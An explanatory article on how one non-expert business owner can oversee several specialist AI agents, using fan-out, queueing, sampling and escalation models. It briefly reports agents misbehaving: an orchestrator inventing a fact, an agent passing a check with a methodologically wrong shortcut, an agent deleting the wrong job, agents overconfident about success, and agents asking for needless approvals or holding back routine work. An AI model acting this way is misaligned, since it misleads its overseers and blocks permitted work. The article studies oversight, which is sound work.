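# How One Non-Expert Can Oversee Many Specialist AI Agents

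## One person in charge of experts she cannot check

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that works in several steps and acts through other software, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines such a system as one that takes a high-level goal from a human principal, splits it into sub-tasks, uses tools or other agents on them, observes the results, and revises its plan until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Under the same definition, the human checks much less often than the system acts. The principal is the person the agents act for, who is responsible for the result. Oversight means noticing when the agents go wrong and being able to correct or stop them. A lay principal has to do this without expertise in the agents' fields.

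A hypothetical bakery owner uses five specialist agents, AI systems that each carry out multi-step work in one field. Their fields are tax, lease and employment law, food safety, the code of her web shop, and insurance. Another agent, the orchestrator, splits each job among them and reports back to her. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026) describes a real team organized this way, with one orchestrator and eight specialist roles, working on the spectra of stars. When a concern needed a scientific decision, the orchestrator took it back to the researchers, who decided. The baker doesn't know enough tax law to make that kind of decision about her tax return, though she has to sign it.

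### Three shortages

Suppose she tells the orchestrator that she wants a second oven and two tables by the window. The job involves all five fields, and her oversight of it can fail for different reasons.

The tax agent reports that cake eaten at the tables is taxed at a different rate from cake taken away in a bag. She can read this one-sentence report in seconds, but she cannot tell whether it is true. She doesn't know enough about tax, and a free afternoon would not change that. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes this distinction for people who rate the output of AI models. It classes mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care as a tractable problem. It classes the difficulty of evaluating hard examples as fundamental, since people can misjudge them even with perfect information and extended time.

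When the web-shop agent writes ingredient lists for ninety products, the owner is the expert, since nobody knows better which of her cakes contain hazelnut. She could check every line against her recipes, but she is short of time. Checking would take an evening, the agent may rewrite the page next week, and she has four other agents to oversee.

Meanwhile the insurance agent asks the orchestrator whether the new oven runs on gas. The orchestrator has no instructions about this and answers that it is electric. She ordered a gas oven and would have caught the mistake immediately, but the message passed between two programs and she never saw it. Her difficulty here is that she cannot see the agents' messages, and it can be severe even on small jobs. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five specialised agents, on one trivia question about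 the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to name two cities. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that teams under an orchestrator can fail because one agent does not pass on information or ask for it, and that messages between model-driven roles can obscure critical information before any person sees an output.

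Each shortage needs its own remedy. If she lacks knowledge, she has to get it from a test, a human accountant, or possibly a second agent that argues against the first. If she lacks time, she needs rules about which decisions come to her and which work she samples. If she can't see what the agents are doing, she needs records, and she needs certain messages between agents to be sent to her as well.

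Fixing one of these problems can also make another worse. A full log of the agents' messages lets her see what they told each other, but reading it takes her whole evening. A summary from the orchestrator saves that time, but it may leave out the error about the gas oven, and she also has to trust that the summary is accurate. If every agent asks permission for every step, she sees more of the work, but after enough routine requests she stops reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

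Much of the published advice assumes that the overseer has the support of an organisation. Passi and Singh say effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour and intervening in time. They want organisations to assign oversight only with the time, training, authority and expertise it requires. Mitchell and colleagues recommend working in shifts, rotating between tasks, and having results approved by someone who does not profit from them. The baker has nobody to rotate with, and the same person who chose the agents, uses them and profits from their work is also supposed to catch their mistakes.

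### What she can judge without expertise

She is not helpless, though. A fair amount of what matters in the agents' work lies within her reach:

- Her own goals and limits. Only she can say that she will not borrow more than a certain sum, or that she would rather lose the tables than quarrel with the landlord. She may not manage to say it all in advance. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) starts from a user who has an intention but can neither specify it fully nor reliably verify the outcome.
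- Facts about her business, such as the gas oven, the hazelnuts and the number of people on the payroll.
- Plain contradictions. If the insurance agent counts six employees and the employment-law agent counts seven, at least one is wrong, and she needs no law to see it. Agreement is weaker evidence. As *AI Agents as a Research Team* points out, giving agents different specialist roles does not by itself mean that different models stand behind them, or that their judgments are statistically independent.
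- Outcomes she can see later. A customer's order arrives or it doesn't. Some outcomes come too late to be of use, and a tax audit three years on is one of them.
- Results that a mechanical test certifies: a trial purchase goes through, a column of figures adds up.
- Results that an outside expert certifies, for a fee. Even experts with narrow competence can help. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from "complementary labels", judgments that rule out a wrong answer without supplying the right one.

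Work can pass a mechanical test and still have faults that the test doesn't measure. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where researchers asked an agent to average the speed of each fruit fly in a video and then average across the group. The agent used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's mean, so the answer fell within the tolerance and passed. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the team found the fault only when they went through the agent's steps. Similarly, the baker could get a checkout page that takes every trial payment correctly but stores card numbers where anyone can read them.

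### Older forms of the problem

Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another, knows more than the party it serves, and may want something different. Kenneth Arrow gave the first formal treatment of contracts under unequal information in the 1960s. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 article on the theory of the firm divided the resulting costs into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on proving its good faith, and the loss that remains despite both. Much of the theory's advice concerns pay and penalties, which have no obvious effect on a software agent and would not help with one that is simply mistaken about the lease.

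Engineers have studied a related problem in supervisory control, where a person directs machines that otherwise run by themselves. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, developed the idea from the 1960s on in his work on remote manipulators. The machine may run continuously while the person checks it from time to time, or it may carry out one instruction, report, and wait for the next. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the weak point is the operator's readiness to step in, because her skill and awareness fade as the automation does more. Mitchell and colleagues now apply this argument to AI agents. A lay principal is in a harder position than Bainbridge's operators because she never had the skill they risked losing.

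Scalable oversight is AI researchers' term for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Dario Amodei and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues shifted the focus to systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Amodei's definition concerns a supervisor who lacks time, while Bowman's mostly concerns one who lacks knowledge. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) also lists the cost of frequent human evaluation as one of the practical difficulties that motivate the field. Neither definition mentions whether the supervisor can see what agents tell each other. The research has also had little practical use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*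 (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no literature on how human oversight could keep up with large volumes of AI output.

### Agents in late 2026

Agents are now capable enough that checking everything they do would defeat the purpose of having them. A common measure of this capability is the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task that an agent should complete with a given probability, usually one half. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks no longer gave reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant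 to AI research were still rising fast and had become harder to measure.

AI models are weaker at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the strongest on the public market, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's time-horizon tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a program can score the result, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people score the work as a whole. Of the baker's five agents, only the one that writes web-shop code does work that a program can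 score, so METR's time-horizon figures are a much weaker guide to the agent that reads her lease.

It is harder to say how many people are in her position. *Small Business Owners Are Replacing Entire Teams With AI* (Hill, 2026) describes founders who manage whole teams of agents across their operations. But US Census figures reported by TechInformed put the share of American businesses using any AI at only 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. In a survey by the web-hosting company Bluehost, which has an interest in the market, 16 percent of small businesses had deployed an agent. The OECD (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, though not a representative sample, and found that most used off-the-shelf products and some were experimenting with agents. A bakery with five agents is therefore plausible, though ahead of most small businesses.

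### Four kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence on how she might cope comes from formal models, which derive results from stated assumptions. For example, if an agent can run alone for twenty minutes before its work slips, and each visit takes the owner five minutes, these figures set the maximum number of agents she can keep going, called the fan-out. Such models show which quantities matter and what would follow from changing them. They cannot show that the assumptions fit a bakery, where a tax agent may make one error on the first page that gives no warning sign, rather than slipping gradually.

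Experiments with people can establish cause and effect, because researchers change one condition and hold the rest steady. Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts supervise a model that is more capable than they are at some task, and experts or an answer key then grade the outcome. One task used specialist exam questions to limit what participants knew, and the other limited their time, giving them five minutes to answer questions on a story of about 5,000 words. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and their own unaided scores by up to 36. That is encouraging for a lay principal, but the study had ten participants, and the researchers left out one in each group of five who did too well unaided to count as a non-expert. The questions were multiple choice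 and there was only one assistant, so the experiment did not test the shortage of sight. Many other experiments use trained operators, so whether their results apply to someone like the baker has to be judged case by case.

Experiments on teams of agents usually leave out the person in charge. Researchers can run one job hundreds of times, with the same model in every role or a different model in each, and count how often an error remains in the final report. This is the best way to learn how mistakes spread between agents, at least on tasks with a known answer, but it doesn't show whether a tired owner would notice a mistake that reached her.

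Observing people as they work with agents shows what they do with real tools and real stakes, but it seldom isolates a cause, and the people observed are mostly experts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied software developers, several of whom felt they had little control over how their agents operate, even though they could read the code those agents wrote. In Passi and Singh's laboratory, the lead researcher checked an agent's analysis of a walking fly by looking at two wavy lines on a plot, one for each front leg. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. The check takes him seconds and almost no attention, but it depends on knowing how a fly walks. The baker has no such check for her insurance policy unless somebody who knows insurance gives her one.

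## Models of how many agents one person can watch

The baker has five agents, and it isn't obvious whether five is too many. The usual estimate of her limit is called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich (2003) proposed in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* for one person operating several robots.

### The fan-out formula

These models start with one robot that an operator has instructed and then left alone. After a while it becomes less effective, perhaps because it has driven up to a tree and stopped. Neglect time is how long the robot takes to fall below the lowest performance the operator will accept. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again.

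The robot's working life is a repeating cycle of neglect time plus interaction time, and it occupies the person only during the interaction. So the share of her attention it demands is

attention demand = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time).

If all the robots are alike, the number that uses up her whole attention is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

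If an agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the overseer's time, its cycle lasts 35 minutes and takes up a seventh of her attention. This gives a fan-out of 7, because she can spend 5 minutes on each of six other agents before the first one needs her again.

The 30 minutes is partly a matter of choice. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) point out in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that accepting a lower standard of performance permits a longer neglect time, so one person can run more robots, though each does worse on average. Olsen and Goodrich add that slowing a robot down also lengthens neglect time, because the robot reaches the next obstacle later. They also warn that a robot able to run unattended for much longer may need instructions so elaborate that writing them uses up the time saved.

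Watching seven agents would also take the baker's whole working day, leaving her no time to bake. If she can spare a fifth of the day, the same arithmetic gives 1.4 agents.

### Waiting, queues and switching

The formula holds only if every agent gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time a vehicle spends waiting for its operator:

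fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With 5 minutes of waiting in each cycle, the example becomes 30 / (5 + 5) + 1, and the answer drops from 7 to 4. An agent may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of unmanned aircraft, failure to notice accounted for 63 to 72 percent of all waiting. The study had only twelve participants, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a forecast. Waiting time depends on how many agents there are, so a figure measured with four agents can't be assumed to hold for eight.

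Waits grow faster than one might expect, because requests don't arrive on a neat rota. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who review AI output. The average wait is the product of three terms:

average wait = [busy share / (1 − busy share)] × [(1 + variability) / 2] × average task length.

Here the busy share is the fraction of her time already taken, and variability is the variance of task length divided by the square of its mean. If visits average five minutes and variability is 1, a request waits an average of 5 minutes when she is busy 50 percent of the time, 20 minutes at 80 percent, and 45 minutes at 90 percent. The seven agents in the fan-out example would keep her busy 100 percent of the time, and the formula then gives no finite wait.

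Bartolucci and Vivo assume that requests arrive at the same rate no matter how many are already waiting. With five agents, the waits would be shorter than this assumption implies, because an agent waiting for an answer sends no further requests. The baker would still want some slack, though. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time, and five agents on a 35-minute cycle would keep her busy 71 percent of the time.

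The variability term matters because a mistake she misses comes back later as a long job. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrations, handling a task by hand takes an hour, while checking an AI draft takes half an hour. About 15 percent of the drafts contain errors that escape the check and return as extra work. The AI route still takes less human time, averaging 0.85 hours per task, but its queue is longer than the manual one until the team is fairly heavily loaded. The inputs are invented, but the effect requires only that most checks are short and a few failures take a long time to fix.

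She could protect herself by capping the time she spends on checks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that a cap limits the reviewer's load, but the backlog may still grow without limit. If her agents produce 40 minutes of checking a day and she allows 30, the backlog grows by 10 minutes daily. After a month it holds 300 minutes of work, and a new item waits ten days. Either the agents must produce less that needs checking, or some of it has to go unchecked.

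The order in which she answers also matters. If only she can answer the waiting questions, and each takes equally long, she should begin with the one whose delay would do the most harm. Choosing is harder when agents may find some answers themselves. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves that no priority score calculated separately for each agent always puts the right question first. In a bakery version of the paper's example, the insurance agent has an urgent question, with a 75 percent chance that the answer is in old records, and the web-shop agent has a less urgent one, with a 10 percent chance. If only these two are waiting, she should answer the insurance agent first. If the food-safety agent also has a minor question that only she can answer, she should start with the web-shop agent, because the insurance agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime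 and leave her free for the third question. The model assumes that her answers are always correct, which is reasonable for questions about her oven but much less so for questions about her tax position.

Finally, switching between agents takes time. The review article *Task switching* (2003) reports that people respond substantially more slowly, and usually make more errors, immediately after changing tasks, and that a chance to prepare reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The experiments used simple laboratory tasks, so they can't show how much larger the effect is when someone goes from an insurance policy to a lease, though it probably is larger. If the baker takes three minutes to remember where the lease agent had got to, a five-minute visit becomes eight, and the original fan-out of 7 falls below 5, even before counting any waiting. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that recovering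 context in this way was the largest limit on fan-out, whatever the robots could do. They also expected choosing whom to visit next to take more effort as the team grows, so interaction time is not really constant.

### Agents in different fields

The formula applies to identical machines that work independently, but the baker's agents differ and depend on one another. For robots that differ, *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003) replaces the single number with a test of whether the shares of attention the robots need add up to no more than 1.

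Suppose each of her agents has a one-hour cycle. In each hour, the tax agent needs 20 minutes of her time, the lease and employment agent 15, the food-safety and insurance agents 10 each, and the web-shop agent 5. That adds up to exactly 60 minutes, so the team passes the test with no slack. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues also require each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to attend to the others. If an agent can run unattended for only 10 minutes, its performance will drop while she spends 20 minutes on the tax agent, even if the total is well under an hour.

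Switching is also harder in a mixed team. Olsen and Goodrich describe differences between robots as a serious problem, because the operator has to recall each robot's abilities as well as its situation. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, note that how hard it is to switch can depend on which two vehicles are involved. A non-expert who switches to a tax agent may have no mental model of tax law to recall, and would then have to learn the subject again each time.

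The agents also depend on one another. The insurance agent needs the right answer about the gas oven, and the employment agent's headcount affects the tax return. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) explains that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when the robots work separately, and can grow faster when they need careful coordination. An orchestrator can take over some of that coordination, but she then has to oversee the orchestrator too.

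### When nobody can tell that performance has dropped

All of these models depend on neglect time, which can be measured only if someone can tell when performance has fallen below the threshold. This is fairly easy for a robot in a maze, but even there, Olsen and Goodrich warn that measures of current effectiveness "can be very wrong." A robot may be approaching its target at full speed while driving into a dead end. In their experiments, users often saw the dead end before the robot detected a problem, and stepped in.

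The baker can't tell when a tax return has gone wrong. If her tax agent misreads a rule on Monday morning, she may see no reason to check on it all week. Based on what she can see, its neglect time is at least a 40-hour week, or 2,400 minutes. With five-minute visits, the formula gives a limit of 481 such agents, because her inability to see errors is counted as the agent's reliability.

Closer monitoring won't fix this. Cummings and Mitchell's operators missed problems that were visible on the screen, such as an aircraft circling when it should have moved on, and a better display or an alarm might have helped. But an alarm for the tax return would need something that can recognise a tax error. Until she has such an alarm, she can use the fan-out formula to estimate how many agents she has time to visit, but not how many she can oversee.

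She does know how many minutes she has, so it makes more sense for her to start from that number and decide which checks are worth doing in that time.

### Ranking the checks

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates an attention budget with two programs that refer risky actions to a human reviewer, one five times a day and the other five hundred. The second nominally provides more oversight but has the worse outcome, because its routine requests draw on the limited attention the reviewer needed for the one dangerous action. The paper models the reviewer's fatigue rather than measuring it in people.

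A simple rule for spending the budget is to rank possible checks by

value per minute = chance of error × size of loss × chance that this check catches the error / minutes spent.

The rule is close to one that Bartolucci and Vivo derive. In their model, a reviewer should examine a draft only if its chance of error exceeds θ / (κK), where θ is the value of a unit of her time, κ is the rate at which reviewing removes errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through.

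The table applies the ranking to the bakery, using illustrative guesses in dollars for all the inputs. For the accountant's review, the $300 fee is subtracted from the expected saving before the division.

| Agent and check | Chance of error | Loss | Chance of catching it | Her minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance: confirm the facts about her oven and staff | 5% | 40,000 | 90% | 10 | 180 |
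| Tax: send the return to an accountant | 20% | 5,000 | 80% | 10 | 50 |
| Web shop: compare nut warnings with her recipes | 10% | 20,000 | 90% | 40 | 45 |
| Food safety: compare the cleaning plan with her kitchen | 10% | 6,000 | 50% | 30 | 10 |
| Lease and employment: read the lease advice herself | 10% | 12,000 | 10% | 30 | 4 |
| Tax: read the return herself | 20% | 5,000 | 5% | 60 | 0.8 |

In 90 minutes, she can do the top four, for an expected saving of $4,400. Reading the lease advice and the tax return herself would also take 90 minutes, but would save $170. A conscientious owner might well choose those two because she understands them least and worries about them most.

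The two plans differ mostly in the chance of catching the error, which is also where a lay principal differs from an expert. Bartolucci and Vivo allow for errors that no amount of reviewing removes. Most errors in a tax return are of this kind when the baker reviews it. The accountant changes the result by raising the chance of catching an error from 5 to 80 percent, and a lawyer might do the same for the lease.

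She has to guess the inputs. There would still be a large gap between 180 and 4 if a guess were wrong by a factor of ten, but a small correction could change the order of the accountant and the nut warnings. She can estimate her catch rate by asking the accountant to plant ten known errors in an old return and counting how many she finds. The chance of error is harder to know, and an agent's general accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

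Ideally, the agents would supply the ranking themselves. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) did something like this with 100 simulated robots, assigning human help according to the robots' uncertainty and risk of failure. Their method achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the alternatives they tested. But all their robots ran the same control program, so the scores were comparable, and any supervisor could help any robot. With specialist agents, "80 percent sure" may not mean the same thing from an insurance agent as from a tax agent. A poor score can also misdirect the supervisor's attention. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows the guard whichever camera detects the most movement, so that in a windstorm he sees only trees.

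Busy periods distort the ranking too. As her time gets scarcer, θ rises, and she rationally lets riskier work through. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, as risky drafts become more common and the queue lengthens, the threshold for checking rises from a 10.6 percent chance of error to 32.9 percent. For the baker, this might happen at the end of the tax year, when she has the least time to check the agents' work even though they have the most to get wrong.

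### Random samples and the rule of three

Some work comes in large numbers of similar items, such as ingredient lists or entries in the accounts, and she can check a random sample of it. If a fraction p of the items contain errors, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all clean is (1 − p)^n. For all but very small samples, this chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if she finds no errors in n items, she can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

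If she checks 30 of her 90 ingredient lists and all are right, the bound is 10 percent, or nine wrong lists. (Since she has seen a third of them, an exact calculation lowers it to seven.) To lower the bound to 1 percent in a large set, she would need to check 300 items and find no errors. Sampling can therefore show whether an agent is generally careless, but it is a bad way to find a single dangerous mistake. If exactly one of the 90 lists omits hazelnuts, a sample of 30 will miss it two times out of three. This is why she compares every nut warning, as shown in the table.

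The draw has to be random, so she should make it herself rather than ask the agent for examples of its work. Clustered errors weaken the result, because she may learn little more from thirty entries in one batch than from one. She has to start counting again after an update to the agent's model.

The rule also assumes that the grader recognises every error in the sample. If the grader catches only a fraction d of errors, a clean sample limits only the rate of errors the grader would notice, and the bound on the true error rate becomes 3/(nd). For the ingredient lists, d is close to 1 because the baker knows her recipes. For tax entries, where her d is 5 percent, thirty clean items give a bound of 200 percent and sixty give 100 percent, so neither sample tells her anything about the error rate. If the accountant grades the same thirty entries and catches 80 percent of errors, a clean result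 gives a bound of 12.5 percent. A mechanical test can do the grading instead for the kinds of error it can detect. The baker can draw the thirty entries and pay for the grading without knowing any tax law.

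## Models of when an agent should stop and ask

Ranking and sampling help the baker check her agents' finished work. Checking afterwards is too late if the insurance agent has already cancelled her old policy and the new insurer then turns her down. The agent needs to stop before it acts and pass the decision to her or to another checker, which is called escalation. Escalation is only worthwhile if the checker's decision is likely to be better than the agent's own.

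### When her answer is worth having

Suppose an agent's plan has a chance p of being wrong, and a wrong plan would cost L. The simplest rule is that the agent should ask when the expected loss exceeds c, the cost of asking:

p × L > c.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves the same rule in terms of confidence. An agent that judges its own accuracy correctly keeps costs lowest by asking whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. If a question takes $20 of the baker's time (c) and a mistake would cost $1,000 (L), the agent should be at least 98 percent sure before it acts alone.

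This rule assumes that asking solves the problem. But a fallible overseer may approve a wrong plan, and she may also talk the agent out of a right one. Let q be the chance that her answer repairs a wrong plan, and r the chance that it spoils a right one. The agent should then ask her only if

p·q·L − (1 − p)·r·L > c.

The first term is the loss she prevents and the second is the loss she causes, assuming that a spoiled plan is as bad as one that was wrong from the start.

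Suppose the tax agent must decide how to write off the new oven, with p = 0.1 and L = $10,000. All figures here are illustrative. An expert with q = 0.8 and r = 0.02 prevents an expected loss of $800 and causes one of $180, for a gain of $620 before the cost of asking. A lay person with q = 0.3 and r = 0.05 prevents an expected loss of $300 and causes one of $450, so asking her loses $150 even if her time is free. Under the simple rule, either answer would be worth $1,000.

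Higher stakes don't make her answer more useful, because L multiplies both terms. If the mistake would cost $100,000, asking her loses $1,500. Her answer helps only if q/r is greater than (1 − p)/p, the odds that the plan is right, which are 9 to 1 here. The expert's q/r is 40 and the baker's is 6, so her answer helps only when the plan has more than a one-in-seven chance of being wrong. As the tax agent gets better, asking her about tax becomes less useful.

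If the insurance agent asks about her own business, such as whether the oven runs on gas, she might have q = 0.95 and r = 0.01. With the same p and L, her answer is worth $860, more than the expert's answer about tax.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a related rule for a small AI model that can hand its work to a larger one. The larger model starts again and is right with probability q, whatever the small one had planned. Leaving aside the computing cost of finishing the job, the small model should hand over if its own chance of being right is below q − c/L. The corrected rule gives the same answer when r = 1 − q. By Shaikh's rule, a checker who is right 80 percent of the time should not replace an agent that is right 90 percent of the time. The expert in the tax example can still help such an agent, because she reads its plan first and usually leaves a correct plan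 alone.

The size of r also depends on what the agent does with an answer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. It proves that always obeying is the best policy only if she never makes such mistakes. Otherwise, a robot does better by treating her orders as evidence of what she wants. The paper still recommends leaning towards obedience, because the robot's model of her may be wrong. If the model omits something she cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. For example, an agent that didn't know the baker wanted to stay on good terms with her landlord might dismiss a sensible instruction as an error. Pointing out the conflict and asking her to confirm would be safer.

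### Sending each question to someone who can answer it

Since q and r vary with the question, an agent has to decide whom to ask as well as whether to ask. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes the same extension in research on automated prediction, where a system with several experts must learn which of them should handle each case. In the bakery, the division might look like this:

| The agent's question | Who or what should answer |
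|---|---|
| Would she pay more of each claim herself in return for a lower premium? | The baker |
| Does the new oven run on gas? | The baker |
| May the agent spend $600 on new checkout software? | The baker |
| Does the checkout still add the right tax? | A trial purchase |
| Has the agent read the repair clause correctly? | A second agent, then a lawyer if the two disagree |
| Can she write off the whole oven this year? | An accountant |

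An irreversible step usually needs both a specialist's check and the overseer's decision. Signing a lease is irreversible, and the baker can't judge whether the lease is sound, so the lawyer should check it first. The agent should then send the baker the result along with its request to sign, so she can decide whether to accept the remaining risk or wait.

Practical guides tend to skip this distinction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent escalate if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if it would exceed a spending limit. *Think Before You Act* (2026) also lists irreversible actions, along with actions that a rule forbids and cases where the agent can't tell whether a rule permits an action. Triggers for spending and irreversibility are sensible because they work even when the agent is wrongly sure of itself. But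 both guides send the decision to a human regardless of what that human knows, so the baker would receive the accountant's questions as well as her own.

An agent can also fail to notice that it needs to ask. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes safety checks for a coding agent, gives the example of a user who wrote "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared computer cluster, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. If the baker has two policies and tells her agent to cancel the old one, the agent could make the same mistake.

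An agent can answer some questions without a human. The insurance agent may find the number of seats in last year's application, though searching takes time and can fail. In the model by Wang and colleagues, each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records, so an agent with nothing else to do should search up to a limit and then ask. The limit depends on how bad an interruption is compared with delay. In one of their examples, the agent should ask immediately if interrupting the person is no worse than 1.5 periods of delay, after one failed search if it is as bad as 3 periods, and after three failed searches if it is as bad as 8.

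An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In another example, giving the agent one extra unit of such work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 percent, yet asking sooner is still the best policy under the model. Judging an agent only by how rarely it asks would therefore be a mistake. However, the model assumes that whatever a search finds is correct. The insurance agent might search the bakery's records and find a form listing an electric oven, which was true of the first oven but not the second.

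### What the message should say

The wording of a question also affects q and r. *Think Before You Act* recommends that an escalation message include the intended action, the rule that made the agent stop, and its reasoning. The following message has all of these, but it wouldn't help the baker:

> I intend to bind the replacement policy, effective 03/01, and cancel the existing cover. Rule 7 (irreversible action) applies. The cooking-exposure endorsement appears to satisfy section 14.2 of the lease. My confidence is 0.82. Do you approve?

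She could only guess, and would probably say yes. This one is better:

> I'm ready to cancel your current insurance and move you to a new policy on March 1. I've stopped because you told me to ask before doing anything that can't be undone, and your current insurer may not take you back at the old price. The new policy costs $900 less a year, but you would pay the first $5,000 of any claim instead of the first $1,000. Could the bakery afford that in a bad month? Could you also confirm that the new oven runs on gas? I told the insurer it does. Your broker has confirmed that the new policy meets your lease terms. If I don't hear from you by February 20, I'll keep the current policy.

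The questions in the second message are about money, risk and her own kitchen. The broker has dealt with the technical question, and she can phone him to make sure. If she is too busy to reply, nothing irreversible happens. The message also leaves out the agent's reasoning about the lease, since she couldn't check it and a fluent argument might persuade her anyway. Anthropic similarly hides its coding agent's explanations from the AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions, so that the agent can't talk that model into a bad decision.

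*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask useful questions. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real obstacle to the task, and recall is the share of obstacles that its questions resolve. The score combines them:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The benchmark penalises agents both for failing to ask and for asking irrelevant questions. Suppose a task has four obstacles. An agent that resolves all of them by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant, scores 0.15. An agent that asks four questions and resolves three obstacles with three of them scores 0.75. But a simulated collaborator who knows the answers replies to the questions, so the benchmark doesn't penalise an agent for asking things a real person might not know.

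### Calibration and learning to defer

The escalation rule needs a value for p, which usually comes from the agent itself. An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right 90 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded at 22 percent of their tasks. Such overconfidence can stop an agent from consulting even a good adviser. If the tax agent puts p at 0.01 when it is really 0.1, it will calculate that asking the expert loses $118, so it won't ask.

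DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and condition. The accuracy a model needed before it would usually act alone was around 54 percent for two models and above 91 percent for four. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold. If the baker's agents run on different models, she can't assume that they are equally likely to be right when they act without asking her.

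Instructions helped somewhat. The researchers told models that a mistake is four times as bad as a question, which means a model should ask when its chance of being right is below 75 percent. When the models also reasoned for longer, one improved from 62 to 79 percent correct decisions about when to ask, and another from 65 to 87 percent. Training the first model to calculate the expected loss raised it to nearly 100 percent, but only if each case came with an accuracy figure. Without one, the model made up a figure and decided correctly about 84 percent of the time.

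These are not the strongest models of late 2026, and newer ones can be too cautious instead. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* notes that users may see problems such as agents asking for unnecessary approvals or holding back routine work.

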